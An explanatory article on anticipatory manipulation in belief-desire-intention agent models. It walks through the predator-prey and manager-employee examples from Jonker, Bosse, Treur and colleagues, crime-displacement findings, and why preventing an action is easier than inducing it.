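# Anticipatory manipulation: how an artificial agent can prevent another agent's action by shaping its beliefs

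## Beliefs, desires, intentions and the prediction of another agent's behaviour

In anticipatory manipulation, one agent, the influencer, predicts what another agent, the target, will want, intend or do, and changes the target's beliefs to prevent an unwanted action before it starts. Either agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) describe an everyday example in *Planning with Theory of Mind*. Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace knows all this, so she can foresee that he will walk north at noon and be disappointed. She can prevent the wasted trip without obstructing him, by telling him at eleven that the truck has moved and so changing his belief about where it is.

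The formal study of such cases began in artificial intelligence. *Temporal Requirements for Anticipatory Reasoning about Intentional Dynamics in Social Contexts* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2001) describes how one agent can attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another and use them to predict what it will do. *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour* (Bosse, Memon and Treur, 2007) implements this idea in a simulation.

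### The belief-desire-intention model

To predict Harold's walk, Grace needs an account of how his states of mind lead to his actions. The formal work uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a common way of describing agents in artificial intelligence. Jonker, Treur and de Vries (2002), in *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions*, keep the terms deliberately simple. An agent believes a fact if it has observed it or heard it from someone, and has received nothing to the contrary since. A desire is a wish for some state of the world or for some action, and an agent may pursue only a few of its desires. An intention is a settled aim to do a particular thing, which the agent carries out once an opportunity comes. An action is what an outsider can see, including speaking and going to look at something as well as moving about.

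Under this definition of belief, Harold gives a colleague's remark as much weight as what he sees himself, and he believes whichever came last, which is why Grace's message works. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller could make the agent weigh the reliability of its sources, but their basic agent does not.

In the model, an agent needs both a desire and a reason belief to form an intention, and an opportunity belief to act on it. Harold wants Lebanese food and has the reason belief that the truck is in the north lot, so he intends to walk there. He sets off when he forms the opportunity belief that his lunch break has begun.

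Jonker and colleagues assume that each of these links holds in both directions. An intention follows whenever the desire and the reason belief are present, and it never occurs unless both came before it. The same applies to the step from intention to action. An influencer needs the forward direction to predict an action and the backward direction to be sure of preventing it, because removing a belief rules out the action only if the action cannot occur without that belief. The backward assumption is less certain. Jonker and colleagues themselves call it debatable that no intention occurs without a desire, and they describe a weaker version of the model that allows for unintended actions. In that version, removing the belief no longer guarantees that the action won't occur, because Harold might drift north out of habit, whatever he believes about the truck.

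Bosse and colleagues trace this pattern to Aristotle's analysis of how humans and animals come to act. In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, he compares action with reasoning. Premises about what is good and what is possible lead to an action, just as two premises in science lead to a conclusion. For example, a creature drinks at once when it has the premises "I want to drink", from appetite, and "this is drink", from perception. Later writers named this the practical syllogism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), Aristotle did not use the expression, and he meant the account to cover every animal that moves itself, from insects to people. Bosse and colleagues restate it as the rule that an agent that desires something will do an act it believes is a means, or the best means, to that end.

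The BDI model splits this single step into two by placing an intention in the middle. Aristotle had already added the proviso that the action follows only if nothing prevents it. The BDI model roughly replaces that proviso with the agent's own belief that it has the opportunity to act, which matters considerably to an influencer. A locked door keeps Harold indoors whether or not he knows it is locked, but falsely believing it is locked also keeps him indoors, and an influencer can create that belief with one sentence.

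Bosse and colleagues note that the standard model offers no generic account of where desires come from, so the modeller has to supply one for each case. Likewise, an influencer who hopes to prevent a desire from forming must know something specific about the target.

### The intentional stance

Grace cannot see inside Harold's head, and an influencer may find nothing that looks like a belief inside a piece of software. The usual justification for attributing beliefs anyway comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will behave as its designer intended, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will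 ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett's working rule is to assume that an agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation of how the agent acquired it. In one of Dennett's two standard examples, a man believes something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, and also believes that Jones is clever and did not mean to deceive him. A belief that an influencer plants by speaking therefore depends on what the target already believes about the speaker.

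The intentional stance is useful because it makes prediction manageable. Jonker and colleagues quote Dennett's example of throwing a brick at someone. It is easy to predict that the person will duck, but hopeless to reach the same prediction by following the physics from brick to eyeball to motor nerve. Dennett argues that the strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time, and that people use it to design better traps for those mammals. It also works on clams and, in a modest way, on thermostats. It works on a chess computer too, which will not take a knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook as a result.

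An observer can use the intentional stance to predict a chess computer's behaviour without deciding whether it really has beliefs. Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that some computers undeniably count as intentional systems because the stance predicts their behaviour most efficiently, whether or not any computer can think or be conscious. In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Anticipatory manipulation needs only the weaker claim. Jonker and colleagues write from the standpoint of an outside observer and assume no inner states, and Bosse and colleagues take an instrumentalist view, on which talk of beliefs and desires is justified because it predicts behaviour well.

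In an example from Jonker and colleagues, an observer attributes an intention to an animal as a compact statement about what it has seen and what it goes on to do. The observer has four records of the animal, each six time steps long, noting when food was in view, whether a screen restricted the animal's movement, and when it ate. In three records, the animal saw food, saw that it had gone, and later saw food again; it ate after the screen was out of the way. In the other record, the animal had never seen food disappear, and it left the food alone although nothing blocked it for the last three steps. The observer can therefore attribute an intention to eat whenever food is visible and the animal has learned from experience that visible food can vanish.

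This method assumes that two copies of an agent with the same history of inputs will be in the same state. Jonker and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for software on a deterministic machine. It is much harder to justify for Harold, whose history Grace knows only in part.

### Theory of mind: predicting and intervening

An agent that attributes mental states to others and reasons with them has a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in their work on chimpanzees. They called it a "theory" because mental states cannot be observed directly, but inferences about them yield predictions. The BDI model could serve as such a theory. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, contrasts stored theories with simulation, in which an agent considers what it would do in the other's position. Simulation depends on the two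 minds being alike, an assumption that is unlikely to hold when one is a person and the other a program.

Psychologists have mostly tested theory of mind as an ability to predict. In the classic false-belief task, Sally puts her marble in a basket and does not see it being moved to a box, and the participant has to say where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a participant can pass by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. Grace could likewise use a rule of thumb to predict Harold's lunch, without attributing any belief to him.

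Ho and colleagues object to the emphasis on prediction, which they compare to treating a theory of cooking as a device for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. People also use their understanding of other minds to change what others think and do, and a good predictor may be useless for that purpose. Suppose Harold leaves by the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door then reliably predicts where he will eat. But if Grace urges him to use the south door today, he will go out, turn round and walk north, because he still believes the truck is in the north lot. She has to change that belief, for instance by getting him to look out of a south window, from which he can see the truck.

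A weak predictor, however, can still be useful for planning. Suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck without revealing its whereabouts to their officemate Luke. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Harold would like a T-shirt but Luke would not, so only Harold goes to the south lot, where he finds his lunch. Grace could form this plan only by working out how a new belief would combine with a desire that Harold had and Luke lacked. A record of Harold's past lunches would not have suggested the plan.

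Grace needs a causal model, which lets her predict what will follow if she changes something as well as what to expect when she merely observes it. Ho and colleagues do not claim that people reason this way all the time. Much social influence is habit. Grace may favour a turn of phrase because Harold smiles at it, without ever asking herself why. Habits and statistical forecasts take less effort than a causal model and cover a large part of daily life, but people can't predict from a habit or plan from a forecast. A causal model supports both prediction and planning, and is most useful when the goal or the circumstances are new.

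Moore and colleagues use "planning theory of mind", a term from Ho and colleagues, for the ability to plan changes to another mind using a causal model of it. They distinguish it from associative theory of mind, which predicts behaviour directly from cues about someone's mental state. An observer can't always tell the two apart. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. The person may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may simply always open the door, and neither the colleague nor a bystander can tell which. A single success at preventing an action is therefore weak evidence that the influencer reasoned about beliefs.

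Jonker and colleagues do not call the links in their model causal, because philosophers have not settled what causation is. They claim only that certain states regularly precede others, but their definitions require each link to hold in every one of the agent's histories under study. This is stricter than regular precedence alone, which would also admit spurious links such as the one between Harold's use of the south door and his walk south. If some of the histories contain outside interference, such links will fail the test. An influencer that has only watched its target, and has never seen anyone intervene, lacks that protection.

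### Preventing or preparing

Jonker and colleagues were thinking of organisations, where roles leave people some freedom and others must anticipate how they will use it. They suggest using a forecast of someone's unwelcome intention to prevent the circumstances likely to produce it or, where those are unavoidable, to prepare for the consequences. Grace would have needed only the forecast to let Harold walk north and have a second lunch ready for him, but to stop him she had to know which belief made him intend to go there.

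Anticipatory manipulation uses prediction to prevent an action, and mistakes matter more here than when prediction is used only to prepare. If Grace makes lunch for a walk that Harold never takes, she is left with a spare lunch, but if she tries to prevent the walk by changing the wrong belief, she alters Harold's view of the world and he still goes north.

"Manipulation" has a neutral sense in this technical literature. Bosse and colleagues write of manipulating the circumstances that are likely to lead to a behaviour, much as an experimenter manipulates a variable, and the full title of their companion paper, *A Two-Level BDI-Agent Model for Theory of Mind* (2007), includes the phrase "social manipulation". In this sense Grace manipulates Harold both when she tells him truthfully that the truck has moved and when she invents the T-shirts. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), however, treat concealment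 as part of manipulation in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*. The BDI model cannot be used to decide whether a given case is objectionable, because it represents which belief changed and what the target then did, but not whether the influencer was honest or whether Harold would have minded.

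## A model of one agent planning to stop another's action

To stop Harold's walk, Grace had to reason backwards from the walk to the belief that would produce it. Bosse and colleagues turn this reasoning into rules that a computer can run. Both agents in their model follow the BDI pattern, but the influencer's beliefs and desires are about the target's mind. For instance, the influencer may believe that the target wants something, or desire that the target not form a certain intention. Bosse and colleagues call this a two-level model because one BDI agent reasons about another.

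In the example, the target is a predator and the influencer is its prey. The idea comes from *Interpreting Minds* (1997), in which Bogdan imagines one organism that wants to rest and another that wants to eat it. He argued that natural selection would favour resting organisms that could counter the attacker by threat or deception, and would therefore favour the ability to identify desires and predict behaviour.

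The model runs in LEADSTO, a language for simulating processes over time. Each rule links a state α to a later state β and has four parameters, e, f, g and h. Once α has held for a duration g, β follows after a delay between e and f and lasts for a duration h. The delays matter because the prey has to finish its plan before the predator attacks.

### The predator's rules

The predator has no theory of mind. It forms beliefs from what it observes and follows three rules:

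1. If it believes that the prey is alone, it desires to eat the prey.
2. If it desires to eat the prey and believes that the prey is not behaving aggressively, it intends to kill the prey.
3. If it intends to kill the prey and believes that the prey is not running fast, it kills the prey.

The belief about aggression is the reason belief, and the belief about running is the opportunity belief. A modeller specifies them with two relations. `has_reason_for` records which belief turns a given desire into a given intention, and `is_opportunity_for` records which belief turns that intention into action. To model a different target, the modeller keeps the general pattern, changes these entries and writes a new rule for where the desire comes from.

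### From an unwanted killing to a wanted observation

The prey begins with one desire, that the predator does not kill it. It cannot bring this about directly, so it looks for something that the killing depends on and that it can change. Its theory of the predator's mind consists of beliefs of the form `depends_on(X, Y)`, meaning that whether X happens depends on whether Y does. Such a belief describes how one of the predator's states leads to another, whereas an ordinary belief about the predator describes only the state it is in now. The prey has eight dependency beliefs:

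- The killing depends on the predator intending to kill.
- The killing depends on the predator not believing that the prey is running fast.
- The intention depends on the predator desiring to eat the prey.
- The intention depends on the predator not believing that the prey is behaving aggressively.
- The desire depends on the predator not believing that other animals surround the prey.
- The beliefs about running, aggression and other animals each depend on the predator observing the fact in question, which makes three more.

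Four rules of desire refinement combine a desire with a dependency belief to produce a more specific desire:

| The influencer desires | It believes that | It comes to desire |
|---|---|---|
| X | X depends on Y | Y |
| X | X depends on not Y | not Y |
| not X | X depends on Y | not Y |
| not X | X depends on not Y | Y |

Under the rules, a single negation carries over to the new desire, and two negations cancel out, much like minus signs in multiplication.

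The prey applies these rules repeatedly, starting from its desire that the predator does not kill it:

1. The killing depends on the intention to kill, so the prey desires that the predator does not form that intention.
2. The killing also depends on the predator *not* believing that the prey is running fast. The negations cancel, so the prey desires that the predator believes it is running fast. That belief depends on observation, so the prey desires that the predator observes it running fast.
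3. The intention depends on the desire to eat, so the prey desires that the predator does not have that desire.
4. The intention also depends on the predator not believing that the prey is aggressive. The prey therefore desires that the predator believes it is aggressive, and so that the predator observes aggressive behaviour.
5. The desire to eat depends on the predator not believing that other animals surround the prey. The prey therefore desires that the predator believes they do, and so that the predator observes them.

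The prey now has three desires about what the predator should see, one for each step in the predator's progress from desire to intention to action, and it can act on each of them.

### The prey's own actions

From here the prey behaves like any other BDI agent. Bosse and colleagues specify its reason and opportunity beliefs as follows:

| What the predator should observe | What the prey does | The prey's reason belief | The prey's opportunity belief |
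|---|---|---|---|
| Other animals around the prey | Calls for help | The predator is paying attention to the prey's gaze | Other animals are nearby |
| Aggressive behaviour | Makes an aggressive display | The predator is paying attention to the prey's gestures | The predator is about to attack |
| Fast running | Runs | The predator is a reasonable distance away | No obstacle blocks the escape route |

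Two further rules connect the agents. Each action has its effect in the world, and the predator observes that effect. For example, a call for help brings other animals. The predator sees them and no longer believes that the prey is alone.

Some of these conditions are hard to reconcile. The display is supposed to keep the predator from forming an intention to kill, but the prey displays only when it believes that the predator is about to attack. If a predator that is about to attack already intends to kill, the display comes too late to prevent that intention. The conditions about gaze and gesture influence what the prey tries to do, but in the model the predator observes every effect of the prey's actions, whether or not it is paying attention.

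### Two simulations and a problem of timing

Bosse and colleagues first ran the predator's rules without any intervention by the prey. At time 1 the predator observes that the prey is alone, and at time 2 it believes this. At time 3 it desires to eat the prey, at time 4 it intends to kill it, and at time 5 it kills it.

In the second simulation, the prey also plans. By time 3 it desires that the predator observe aggressive behaviour, and at time 4 it intends to make the display. It does so when the opportunity arises. The predator sees the display at time 8 and never kills the prey.

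However, the two simulations start from different situations. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the second omits the first three world states of the first. With those states included, the predator would have killed the prey before it could act. But omitting them also removes the danger. Under the model's rules, the predator desires to eat the prey only if it has observed that the prey is alone. In the second simulation it never observes this, so it would have spared the prey even if the prey had done nothing. The second simulation therefore shows that the rules lead from the prey's first desire to its three actions, but not that those actions saved it.

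The first simulation suggests how quickly the prey would have had to act. Each of the predator's steps takes one unit of time. For the prey to prevent the killing at time 5, the predator's belief about running would have to change by time 4, so the predator would have to see the prey running by time 3. For the prey to prevent the intention, the predator would have to see the display by time 2. Preventing the desire would require the predator to see other animals at time 1. In the second simulation, the prey is still refining its desires at time 3, and the predator sees the display five steps later.

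An influencer can thus identify the right belief and still fail, because it has to finish planning, act and change the target's belief before the target takes the step that depends on that belief. Different delays in the rules could solve this problem, as Bosse and colleagues suggest, but without measurements of how fast the two animals reason and react, the modeller's choice of delays would determine the outcome.

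The prey could also plan in advance, because its refinement needs only its own desire and its dependency beliefs. It could work out all three responses before any predator appeared, and would then only have to check its reason and opportunity beliefs when one came. But planning from only its own desire and dependency beliefs means the prey never predicts whether a particular predator will attack, so it might waste effort on one that posed no threat.

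### When desire refinement works

Desire refinement can prevent X by removing Y only if Y is necessary for X. The simulation meets this condition because the predator has only one rule for forming the intention to kill, and that rule requires it to believe that the prey is not aggressive. If a second rule made the predator attack even aggressive prey when starving, the intention would no longer depend on that belief, and a starving predator would ignore the display. Running would still save the prey, because the killing would still depend on the belief that the prey is slow. A mistaken belief about a dependency therefore spoils only the plans that rely on it.

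To bring something about, the prey needs a sufficient condition, not just a necessary one. Someone who wants a cake has good reason to want eggs, but buying eggs does not produce a cake. The prey wants the predator to believe that the prey is running fast, and infers that it wants the predator to observe this. The observation has to be sufficient for the belief, or the predator might see the prey run and remain unconvinced. Bosse and colleagues use `depends_on` for both kinds of link, so their notation does not distinguish them. The plan succeeds because the predator is a naive target, which believes whatever it observes or is told without asking why. If the predator were suspicious, the observation would not produce the belief, even if the prey had every other dependency right.

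The prey's theory also differs slightly from the predator's actual rules. To form the intention, the predator must believe that the prey is not aggressive, but in the prey's theory it is enough that the predator does not believe the prey is aggressive. A predator with no opinion would therefore not attack, but the prey cannot infer this from its theory. As a result, the prey considers only ways of giving the predator a new belief, and misses the option of hiding so that the predator learns nothing about its behaviour. The display can still work, provided that seeing it displaces the predator's earlier belief, as it does under the definition of belief in Jonker and colleagues.

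The model does not distinguish true signals from feigned ones. Bosse and colleagues describe the predator as believing that the prey is weak, but the formal rule depends only on whether the prey shows aggressive behaviour. A strong animal that is ready to fight and a weak one that is bluffing therefore have the same effect on the predator. The same research group made deception explicit in *Emergent Storylines Based on Autonomous Characters with Mindreading Capabilities* (Bosse, Memon and Treur, 2007), where they generated a soap-opera plot in which some characters use their understanding of others to mislead and manipulate them.

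The prey also does more than it needs to. It calls for help, threatens and runs, although Bosse and colleagues note that changing any one of the predator's observations would be enough. For convenience, they left out a step for choosing among these actions, so the model doesn't weigh their drawbacks or allow one to undermine another. A real predator might well see running as a sign of weakness, for example, but in the model running doesn't change the predator's belief about aggression.

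The simulation is weak evidence about animals. Bosse and colleagues call their validation "relative" because they compared the model only with the literature on which they had built it. They note that earlier studies attributed theory of mind to chimpanzees, macaques and dogs without a computational model, and their own model makes one such account precise enough to run. But a prey with three reflexes could behave the same way without any beliefs about the predator's mind. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could change what the predator responds to. Once the prey had learned the new dependency, it would choose a different action if it was planning, but go on as before if it had only fixed reflexes.

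### Learning the target's rules by observation

Bosse and colleagues assume that the prey already knows the relevant part of the predator's rules. Jonker and colleagues had earlier worked out how an observer could obtain such knowledge from behaviour alone. The observer records the target's inputs (what it observes and hears) and outputs (what it does and communicates) at each point in time. It then looks for a statement about the target's past inputs that can be used in place of a mental state.

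Take an intention to do some action A. Let β(t) mean that at time t the target believes it has the opportunity, and let γ(t) be the candidate statement about its past. The candidate qualifies if it meets two conditions in every recorded history:

- Sufficiency: if γ and β both hold at time t₁, the target does A at t₁ or later.
- Necessity: if the target does A at time t₂, then γ and β both held at some time no later than t₂.

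The conditions for a desire have the same form, except that the intention replaces the action and the reason belief replaces the opportunity belief. The prey can derive its dependency beliefs from the necessity conditions. If the target has never acted without a certain intention, an observer can conclude that the action depends on that intention.

In the example of the feeding animal, the observer can attribute a desire as well as an intention. In one record, the animal sees food at time 0. At time 1 it finds the food gone, and the observer attributes to it a desire to eat. Jonker and colleagues remark that the animal desires what is no longer present. When the food returns at time 2, the animal has a reason to eat, and so an intention. Removing the screen at time 3 gives it the opportunity, and it eats at time 4.

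The example does not quite satisfy the formal conditions, which require the desire and the reason belief to hold at the same moment. This desire exists only while food is absent, but the reason belief is that food is present. The attribution works if the desire lasts until the food comes back.

Four records are also too few to identify the animal's rule. They fit the rule about vanishing food, but they fit equally well a rule that the animal eats only if food was in view at time 0 or time 1. If the first rule is right, an influencer could stop the animal from eating by making sure that visible food never vanished, but if the second is right, it would have to keep food out of sight for the first two time steps. The influencer could find out which rule is right by keeping food out of sight until time 2, then showing it, removing it and bringing it back.

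Finding a suitable statement can take a lot of computation, because the observer may have to inspect many histories. Jonker and colleagues compare the search to a form of machine learning, and they implemented it in an agent that automatically identifies another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Once the agent has found a statement, using it takes little computation. The agent checks the statement against the target's current history to predict what the target will do, or against variations on that history to see what the agent could change.

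This differs from plan recognition, in which an observer infers someone's goal from the actions it sees in a single encounter and its knowledge of what those actions usually achieve. Jonker and colleagues' model does not need that knowledge, but it needs records of the target's earlier behaviour. A prey animal meeting its first predator has no such records, though evolution may have built the relevant knowledge into it, as Bogdan's argument would suggest.

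Jonker and colleagues warn that the approach is likely to fail if the target is not deterministic. The conditions allow no exceptions, so the observer could not identify an intention from the past inputs of a predator that attacks nine times out of ten in identical circumstances. If the observer added conditions until they explained the tenth case, the resulting rule would fit the records but would not predict new behaviour. Even a deterministic target can look random to an observer that missed part of its history. A predator once injured by a porcupine may avoid prey that an inexperienced predator would attack, and their recent observations would not explain the difference.

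Jonker and colleagues also assume that the observer already knows where the target ends and its environment begins, and which of the target's movements count as actions. They describe this assumption as severe. For example, a prey animal that mistakes a predator's yawn for a threat will have inaccurate records of the predator's actions, however carefully it analyses them.

### Later versions and models with probabilities

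The group developed the two-level model further. *A Two-Level BDI-Agent Model for Theory of Mind* compares it at greater length with other computational models. Bosse, Memon and Treur (2011) covered the approach in a 44-page journal article, *A Recursive BDI Agent Model for Theory of Mind and its Applications*. "Recursive" means that one BDI model contains another, as the prey's does. Memon (2010) applied theory of mind in a doctoral thesis on ambient intelligence, the design of computing devices that blend into their surroundings and respond to the people in them. The agents in the thesis interpret emotions and attention as well as beliefs and desires.

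In *Simulation-Based Story Generation with a Theory of Mind*, Chang and Soo present social planning, a technique in which a fictional character pursues its goals by reasoning about what other characters think and how to influence them. They argue that this kind of deliberate influence underlies most stories.

A different family of models avoids the main limitation, which is that beliefs are all-or-nothing. Pynadath and Marsella (2005) describe PsychSim, a simulation tool whose agents use decision theory. Each agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and numerical values to possible outcomes, then chooses the action with the best expected result. It also has models of the other agents, which may include their models of it. Pynadath and Marsella translated psychological theories of influence into these terms, so that an agent can judge degrees of believability. They illustrate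 the tool with a scenario about school violence.

Invented numbers can illustrate how probabilities would extend the predator example. Suppose the prey thinks that a display has a 60 per cent chance of preventing an attack, and that running has an 80 per cent chance. Being killed has a value of −100. Running has a value of −25 because the prey loses its feeding ground, and the display has a value of 0.

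- Display only: 0.4 × −100 = −40
- Run only: 0.2 × −100 − 25 = −45
- Both, if their chances of failure are independent: 0.4 × 0.2 × −100 − 25 = −33

If the prey takes only one action, the display is the better choice, even though running is more likely to work. Doing both is better still. The two-level prey also takes more than one action, but it has no reason to, because it is certain that each would succeed. The extra effort could make sense for a prey that doubted its theory of the predator.

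This flexibility requires someone to supply the probabilities and values, and a small change in them can alter the choice. If the penalty for running were 35 instead of 25, doing both would score −43 and the prey would do better to rely on the display alone. The two-level model needs only a list of dependencies, and anyone reading it can trace which of the predator's beliefs each action was meant to change. Bosse and colleagues planned to explore adding probabilities to their rules.

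## Three places to intervene: the desire, the intention and the action

The prey in the simulation tries to interrupt every step that leads the predator to attack. An influencer that has less time, or that must keep working with its target, has to choose where to intervene. An office example from Jonker and colleagues makes the options easy to compare.

### The manager and the employee

A manager notices that an employee usually cooperates but sometimes tries to get out of a task. He does this when his own agenda is full and he thinks that colleagues with more free time could do the work. After watching for longer, the manager sees that it happens mostly when a task arrives shortly before its deadline and the employee had no chance to prepare for it. Jonker and colleagues turn these observations into three rules:

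1. The employee desires to avoid the task if he hears the request, sees that the task is urgent, and has never heard before that it might come.
2. He intends to avoid the task if he has that desire and believes that his colleagues are capable of doing it and are not fully booked.
3. He rejects the task if he has that intention and believes that his own agenda is full.

The two beliefs about his colleagues together make up the reason belief, and the belief about his own agenda is the opportunity belief. A full agenda counts as an opportunity because the action is saying no to a manager, and being busy presumably gives him an acceptable excuse.

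The manager can prevent the desire by giving advance notice. If the manager mentions on Monday that an urgent task may come up on Thursday, the employee has already heard of it when the request comes, so one condition for the desire fails. Under the formal rule, notice at any earlier moment is enough, even one minute before the request. A more realistic rule would require enough notice for the employee to plan around the task.

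To prevent the intention, the manager can tell the employee that no one else has the expertise the task requires. The employee may still want to avoid the task, but he no longer believes a colleague could take it. The reason belief combines two claims, so the manager could also attack the other one by saying that the colleagues are fully booked. The rule applies whether or not either remark is honest.

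To prevent the action, the manager can take a task off the employee's agenda, perhaps one of the less interesting ones, and give it to a colleague. This changes the world and not only a belief, because the employee really does have more time. (Slater (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, assesses whether language models can induce beliefs in this way, through planning and action.) But the rule refers to what the employee believes about his agenda, so he also has to notice the gap before he answers. The manager could simply tell him that his agenda has room, but if that were false, he would find out the next time he looked, and the newer observation would replace the belief. After a real reallocation, looking at the agenda confirms the belief.

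As a side effect, reallocation makes the colleague who takes over the task busier. If all the colleagues' agendas fill up, the employee loses part of his reason for avoiding the next task as well.

### Timing, knowledge and what remains

Jonker and colleagues do not rank the three remedies, but their rules imply some clear differences.

| | Preventing the desire | Preventing the intention | Preventing the action |
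|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Advance notice | "Only you have the expertise" | Moving a task off the agenda |
| Latest moment | Before the request | Before he settles on avoiding the task | Before he answers |
| What the manager must know | What makes him want to avoid a task | Why he thinks avoiding it makes sense | What he needs in order to refuse |
| What remains | No wish to avoid the task | The wish | The wish and the intention |

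The manager has to give advance notice while the task is only a possibility. If one such task in five arrives, the manager gives five warnings for every one that proves useful. The other two remedies can wait until the task is certain, but the manager then has little time to use them. The manager can include the remark about expertise in the request itself, but a reallocation is harder to fit in because the employee may refuse in the same conversation.

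Advance notice also requires the most specific knowledge of the employee. The manager learned that short notice mattered only by studying this employee for some time. To use reallocation, the manager needs to know only that the employee refuses when his agenda is full, not why he wants to refuse.

The later the manager intervenes, the more of the employee's motivation survives. Suppose the remark about expertise works, but an hour later a colleague mentions having done a similar task last year. The employee regains his reason belief and, if he still wants to avoid the task, forms the intention. After a reallocation, even less has to change for him to refuse, because any new appointment that fills the gap in his agenda meets the last condition. How long the manager must maintain the belief depends on how long the desire or intention lasts, which the three rules do not specify.

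### Substitute actions and other motives

An employee who wants to escape a task might refuse it, call in sick or do it so carelessly that nobody asks him again. If he has two possible motives, the short notice and a dislike of the client, there are six combinations of motive and action.

Advance notice removes the three combinations that start from short notice. Unless the employee dislikes the client, he then has no reason to refuse, call in sick or do careless work. Clearing his agenda removes only the two combinations that end in refusal, one for each motive. Four combinations remain, and an employee who still intends to avoid the task may turn to one of them. The manager can stop refusals by dealing with one opportunity or both desires, but stopping every kind of avoidance requires dealing with both desires or all three opportunities.

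Preventing the intention can be narrower than preventing the desire or the action. In the notation of Bosse and colleagues, an opportunity is tied to an action, whatever desire lies behind it, whereas a reason is tied to one pairing of a desire with an action. Refuting a reason may therefore remove only one of the six combinations, though it removes more when the same belief supports several of them. For example, an employee who thinks that nobody else can do the work might also hesitate to call in sick.

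An influencer should prefer to prevent the desire when anything the target might do to satisfy it would be harmful. It should prefer to remove the opportunity when the problem is one particular action that the target could have many motives for taking.

Criminologists have studied how often people switch to a substitute when they lose an opportunity. Locks, street lighting and patrols make crimes harder to commit without changing why anyone wants to commit them. Critics have long suspected that such measures only move crime elsewhere, an effect called displacement. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), in *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), gives the example of burglars who turn to armed robbery, but considers displacement the exception. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations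 of crime-prevention projects, which yielded 574 observations. They found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the crimes or places the project had targeted, in 27 per cent.

A later review by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gives a higher figure. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reports some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and a spread of benefits in 30 of the 33 that looked for one. Part of the difference is probably due to the counting method, since CREST counted a whole study if it showed any displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately.

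Most of the displacement CREST found was to nearby places. The employee who calls in sick instead of refusing is more like an offender who changes method, which only a handful of studies observed. Two of these concerned better security against burglary, and in another, pirates changed their tactics after ships and ports improved their security. CREST warns that many of the studies lack the controls needed to show that the measure caused the change. Removing an opportunity leaves a real risk that the target will do something else instead, but many targets give up. A manager who clears the employee's agenda has reason to watch for sick days, but not to assume they will follow.

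An adversary could interfere with more than the desire, the intention and the action. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) lists six ways to reduce the agency of a BDI agent. Some correspond roughly to the manager's remedies, such as influencing the agent's desires or making it believe that they are unachievable. Others impair its abilities, such as planning or telling good information from bad. Impairing this last ability would affect reason and opportunity beliefs for every action at once, so it is much less selective than anything the manager does.

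### Why preventing is easier than inducing

The employee refuses only if he has the desire, the reason belief and the opportunity belief. Someone can therefore prevent the refusal by removing any one of these conditions, but would have to supply all three to bring it about in an employee who starts with none.

Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, explain the same asymmetry with a trip to the post office. To get Anne to go there, you have to make sure that she believes it is open and that she has something to send. To stop her, you can tell her it is closed or post her parcel for her.

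Another office example from Jonker and colleagues shows how hard it is to induce an action. An employee has found a recurring problem and a solution, and he wants his manager to let him work on it. If he presents the solution straight away, the manager won't believe that the problem is worth the effort. If he presents only the problem, the manager will think about it for a while, find no solution and forget it. Both plans fail because they produce only some of what the manager needs. The employee instead decides to describe the problem and drop hints that lead towards his solution, so that the manager feels partly responsible for it and wants him to carry it out. Preventing an action is much simpler in a companion example. An employee who has made a serious mistake expects his manager to try to fire him on learning who caused the problem, so he only has to keep the manager from forming that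 one belief.

Preventing an action can be much more likely to succeed than inducing it. Suppose an influencer sends three messages, one for each condition, and each works with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Prevention succeeds if at least one message works, which has probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 per cent. Inducing the action requires all three to work, which has probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent.

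| Conditions, with one message for each | Chance of preventing | Chance of inducing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 21.6% |

Preventing an action and inducing it are equally hard when the action depends on a single condition, but each further condition makes it easier to prevent and harder to induce. As Jonker and colleagues describe it, the manager's plan combines advance notice with the remark about expertise. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance of working, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one worked.

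These figures assume that the three messages succeed or fail independently. But an employee who has stopped listening to the manager will ignore all three. Suppose he listens with probability 0.75, and each message then works independently with probability 0.8. Each message alone still has a 60 per cent chance of working, but three of them now prevent the refusal only 74.4 per cent of the time, and three messages meant to induce an action succeed 38.4 per cent of the time. If the messages always succeeded or failed together, both figures would be 60 per cent, and preventing an action would be no easier than inducing one.

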